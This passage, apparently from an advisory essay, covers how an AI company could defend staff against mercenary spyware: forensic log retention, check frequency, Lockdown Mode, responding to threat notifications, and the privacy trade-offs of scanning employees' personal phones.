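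An update can destroy evidence of spyware. Examiners used to find old Pegasus and Predator infections in an iPhone's shutdown log. iOS 26 overwrote this log at each restart, which erased the history on many older phones. Apple reversed the change in iOS 26.2. iVerify says that versions of the spyware from 2023 onwards don't leave these traces.

How often a company should check depends on how long the traces last. If they last *d* days and the company checks every *T* days, traces of a single attack at a random time will still be there at the next check with probability *d*/*T*, or with certainty if *d* is at least *T*. With traces that last 30 days, a check every 90 days would catch one attack in three. A scanner that recognised only half of the traces would catch one in six, or half if the checks were monthly. These durations are invented, since nobody has published reliable ones, but they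 show why an annual check is of little use without long-lasting logs.

Intrusion Logging considerably improves the chance of detecting an attack on supported Android phones. Google's *Log your Android device activity with Advanced Protection* says that existing logs remain stored for 12 months after the owner turns the feature off. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, said the feature could reveal attacks "even months after the fact", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches Android Spyware Forensics Tool for High-Risk Users*.

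Apple may be moving in a similar direction. Calif found that a test version of iOS 27.2 included Endpoint Security, which on Macs lets security software watch programs as they run. If Apple let security companies use it on iPhones, they would depend less on whatever the phone happened to record.

### Two attacks as a test

The usual advice about suspicious links was hard to apply to the false vaccination text sent to Seaford. Apple tells users not to open links from unknown senders, but this message appeared to come from a known service and gave the correct details of her appointment. She would have been safe from this attack if she had opened the vaccination website herself instead of tapping the link. Going directly to the website works even when every detail in the message is correct, but few people do it every time.

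Lockdown Mode did not exist in 2021, but on a current iPhone it would make the link unavailable in Messages. If the target typed the address into Safari, its browser restrictions would still apply. It would probably also help against a zero-click attack through an iMessage attachment, like the one on Kaspersky, because it blocks most attachment types.

| Measure | One-click text with correct details | Zero-click attack |
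|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | Probably helps | Probably helps if the attack needs a blocked feature |
| iPhone memory protection | May break the exploit after the tap | May break the exploit |
| Android's Advanced Protection | May flag the text or break the exploit | May break the exploit |
| WhatsApp's strict settings | No help with an ordinary text | May help against strangers on WhatsApp |
| Prompt updates | Help only if the flaw has a fix | Help only if the flaw has a fix |
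| Restarts | May end the infection | May end it, but the attacker can return |
| Ad blocking | No help | Helps only if the attack uses an advert |
| Hardware sign-in key | Does not stop the infection | Does not stop the infection |
| Separate phone | Limits what the attacker gets | Limits what the attacker gets |
| No phones in meetings | Protects what people say there | Protects what people say there |
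| Forensic checks | May find the infection later | May find the infection later |

The October 2026 attacks would be a better test of the current defences, but nobody had published a technical analysis of the affected phones when Soha's *Tất cả người dùng iPhone chú ý cảnh báo khẩn từ Apple* (2026) covered the attacks. It is therefore unclear whether Lockdown Mode would have stopped them.

For the few employees who know the most valuable secrets, a company would do best to start with recent phones in Lockdown Mode and a rule against phones in sensitive meetings. Lockdown Mode makes infection less likely, and the rule still protects those meetings if a phone is infected anyway.

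### When an employee receives a warning

The employee should first check that the warning is real by typing in the address of Apple's account page and signing in, since a genuine notification appears at the top of the page. Apple never uses these notifications to ask anyone to click a link, install anything or give a password. The employee should then contact their employer from a different device, because whoever controls the phone could read a message sent from it.

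A phone suspected of infection is evidence, and TechRepublic reports that Access Now advises against erasing it. Employers usually wipe suspect devices, but this would destroy the best chance of learning what happened. Access Now's advice is in some tension with Apple's advice to turn on Lockdown Mode, which restarts the phone. A restart may stop the spying, but it may also remove an implant that examiners could have recovered. A sensible order is to stop using the phone for anything private, ask an examiner how to copy its data, and only then restart or update it. If expert help is days away, stopping the attack may matter more than preserving every trace.

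The examiner should be independent of the employer, even though an internal team may know the company's systems better. The company has an interest in finding that nothing serious happened, and the employee may not want colleagues to see private material. Access Now's helpline mainly serves civil society groups, so an AI company should arrange for a commercial or academic examiner in advance. Because traces vanish easily, a clean result should not end the investigation.

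Without waiting for the result, the company should use a clean device to end all the employee's login sessions, replace their passwords and keys, and check the logs for unusual use of the accounts. A new password typed into an infected phone would go straight to the attacker. Ending the sessions matters because a stolen login token may keep working after a password change.

The company also needs to find out who else is affected. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said that a notification often starts an investigation that "reveals many, many more cases", according to Financial Express. The obvious people to check are the employee's teammates and anyone who went on the same trip or worked on the same negotiation.

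The investigation should also cover relatives' phones, as Elies Campo's case showed. The company has no authority over those phones, and a parent abroad may have good reason not to send data to an American company, so it could pay for an examiner who reports only to the relatives. Relatives may prefer a new phone, or advice on updates and Lockdown Mode, to an examination.

An employee who has just learned that a government may have read years of their private messages could need legal advice, counselling or help with relatives' safety. Suspending them or treating them as a suspect would discourage colleagues from reporting warnings. The company may have to restrict the employee's access for a while, but it can explain why and protect their pay and position.

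### Scanning phones that employees own

Regular checks work best if everyone takes part, but many employees would object to an employer examining their personal phones. The data can show which apps somebody uses, which can reveal a health problem, a religion or a search for another job. Intrusion Logging can reveal even more because it can include browsing history. An employee who is talking to a journalist or a regulator about the company's safety practices would have particular reason to refuse.

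Consent does not fully answer this objection, because people find it hard to refuse an employer who controls their pay and, for some foreign staff, their visa. A store of scans would also attract the governments the company is worried about, and a court might order the company to hand it over, so keeping one could put exiles on the staff in new danger.

Supporters of scanning can reply that an infected personal phone also exposes colleagues, who never agreed to that risk, and that many checks collect far less than a full copy of the phone. Amnesty says the older kinds of Android diagnostic file contain little or no private data. These replies justify offering checks, but they don't show that the employer needs to see the results.

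A company can avoid much of the conflict by issuing work phones, scanning those, and keeping its accounts off personal ones. But an attacker may target the personal phone instead, as in the case of the exploit developer whom Apple warned. For personal phones, the company could pay an outside examiner who gives the results to the employee and then deletes the data. The employee would agree to report a confirmed infection, and the company would learn nothing else.

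Voluntary checks depend on trust, and some employees with infected phones might not come forward. Compulsory scanning would in theory find more infections, but people with something to hide from their employer could submit a second phone. Local employment and data protection law may also limit what a company can demand. Voluntary checks by a trustworthy examiner may well reach more of the infected phones.
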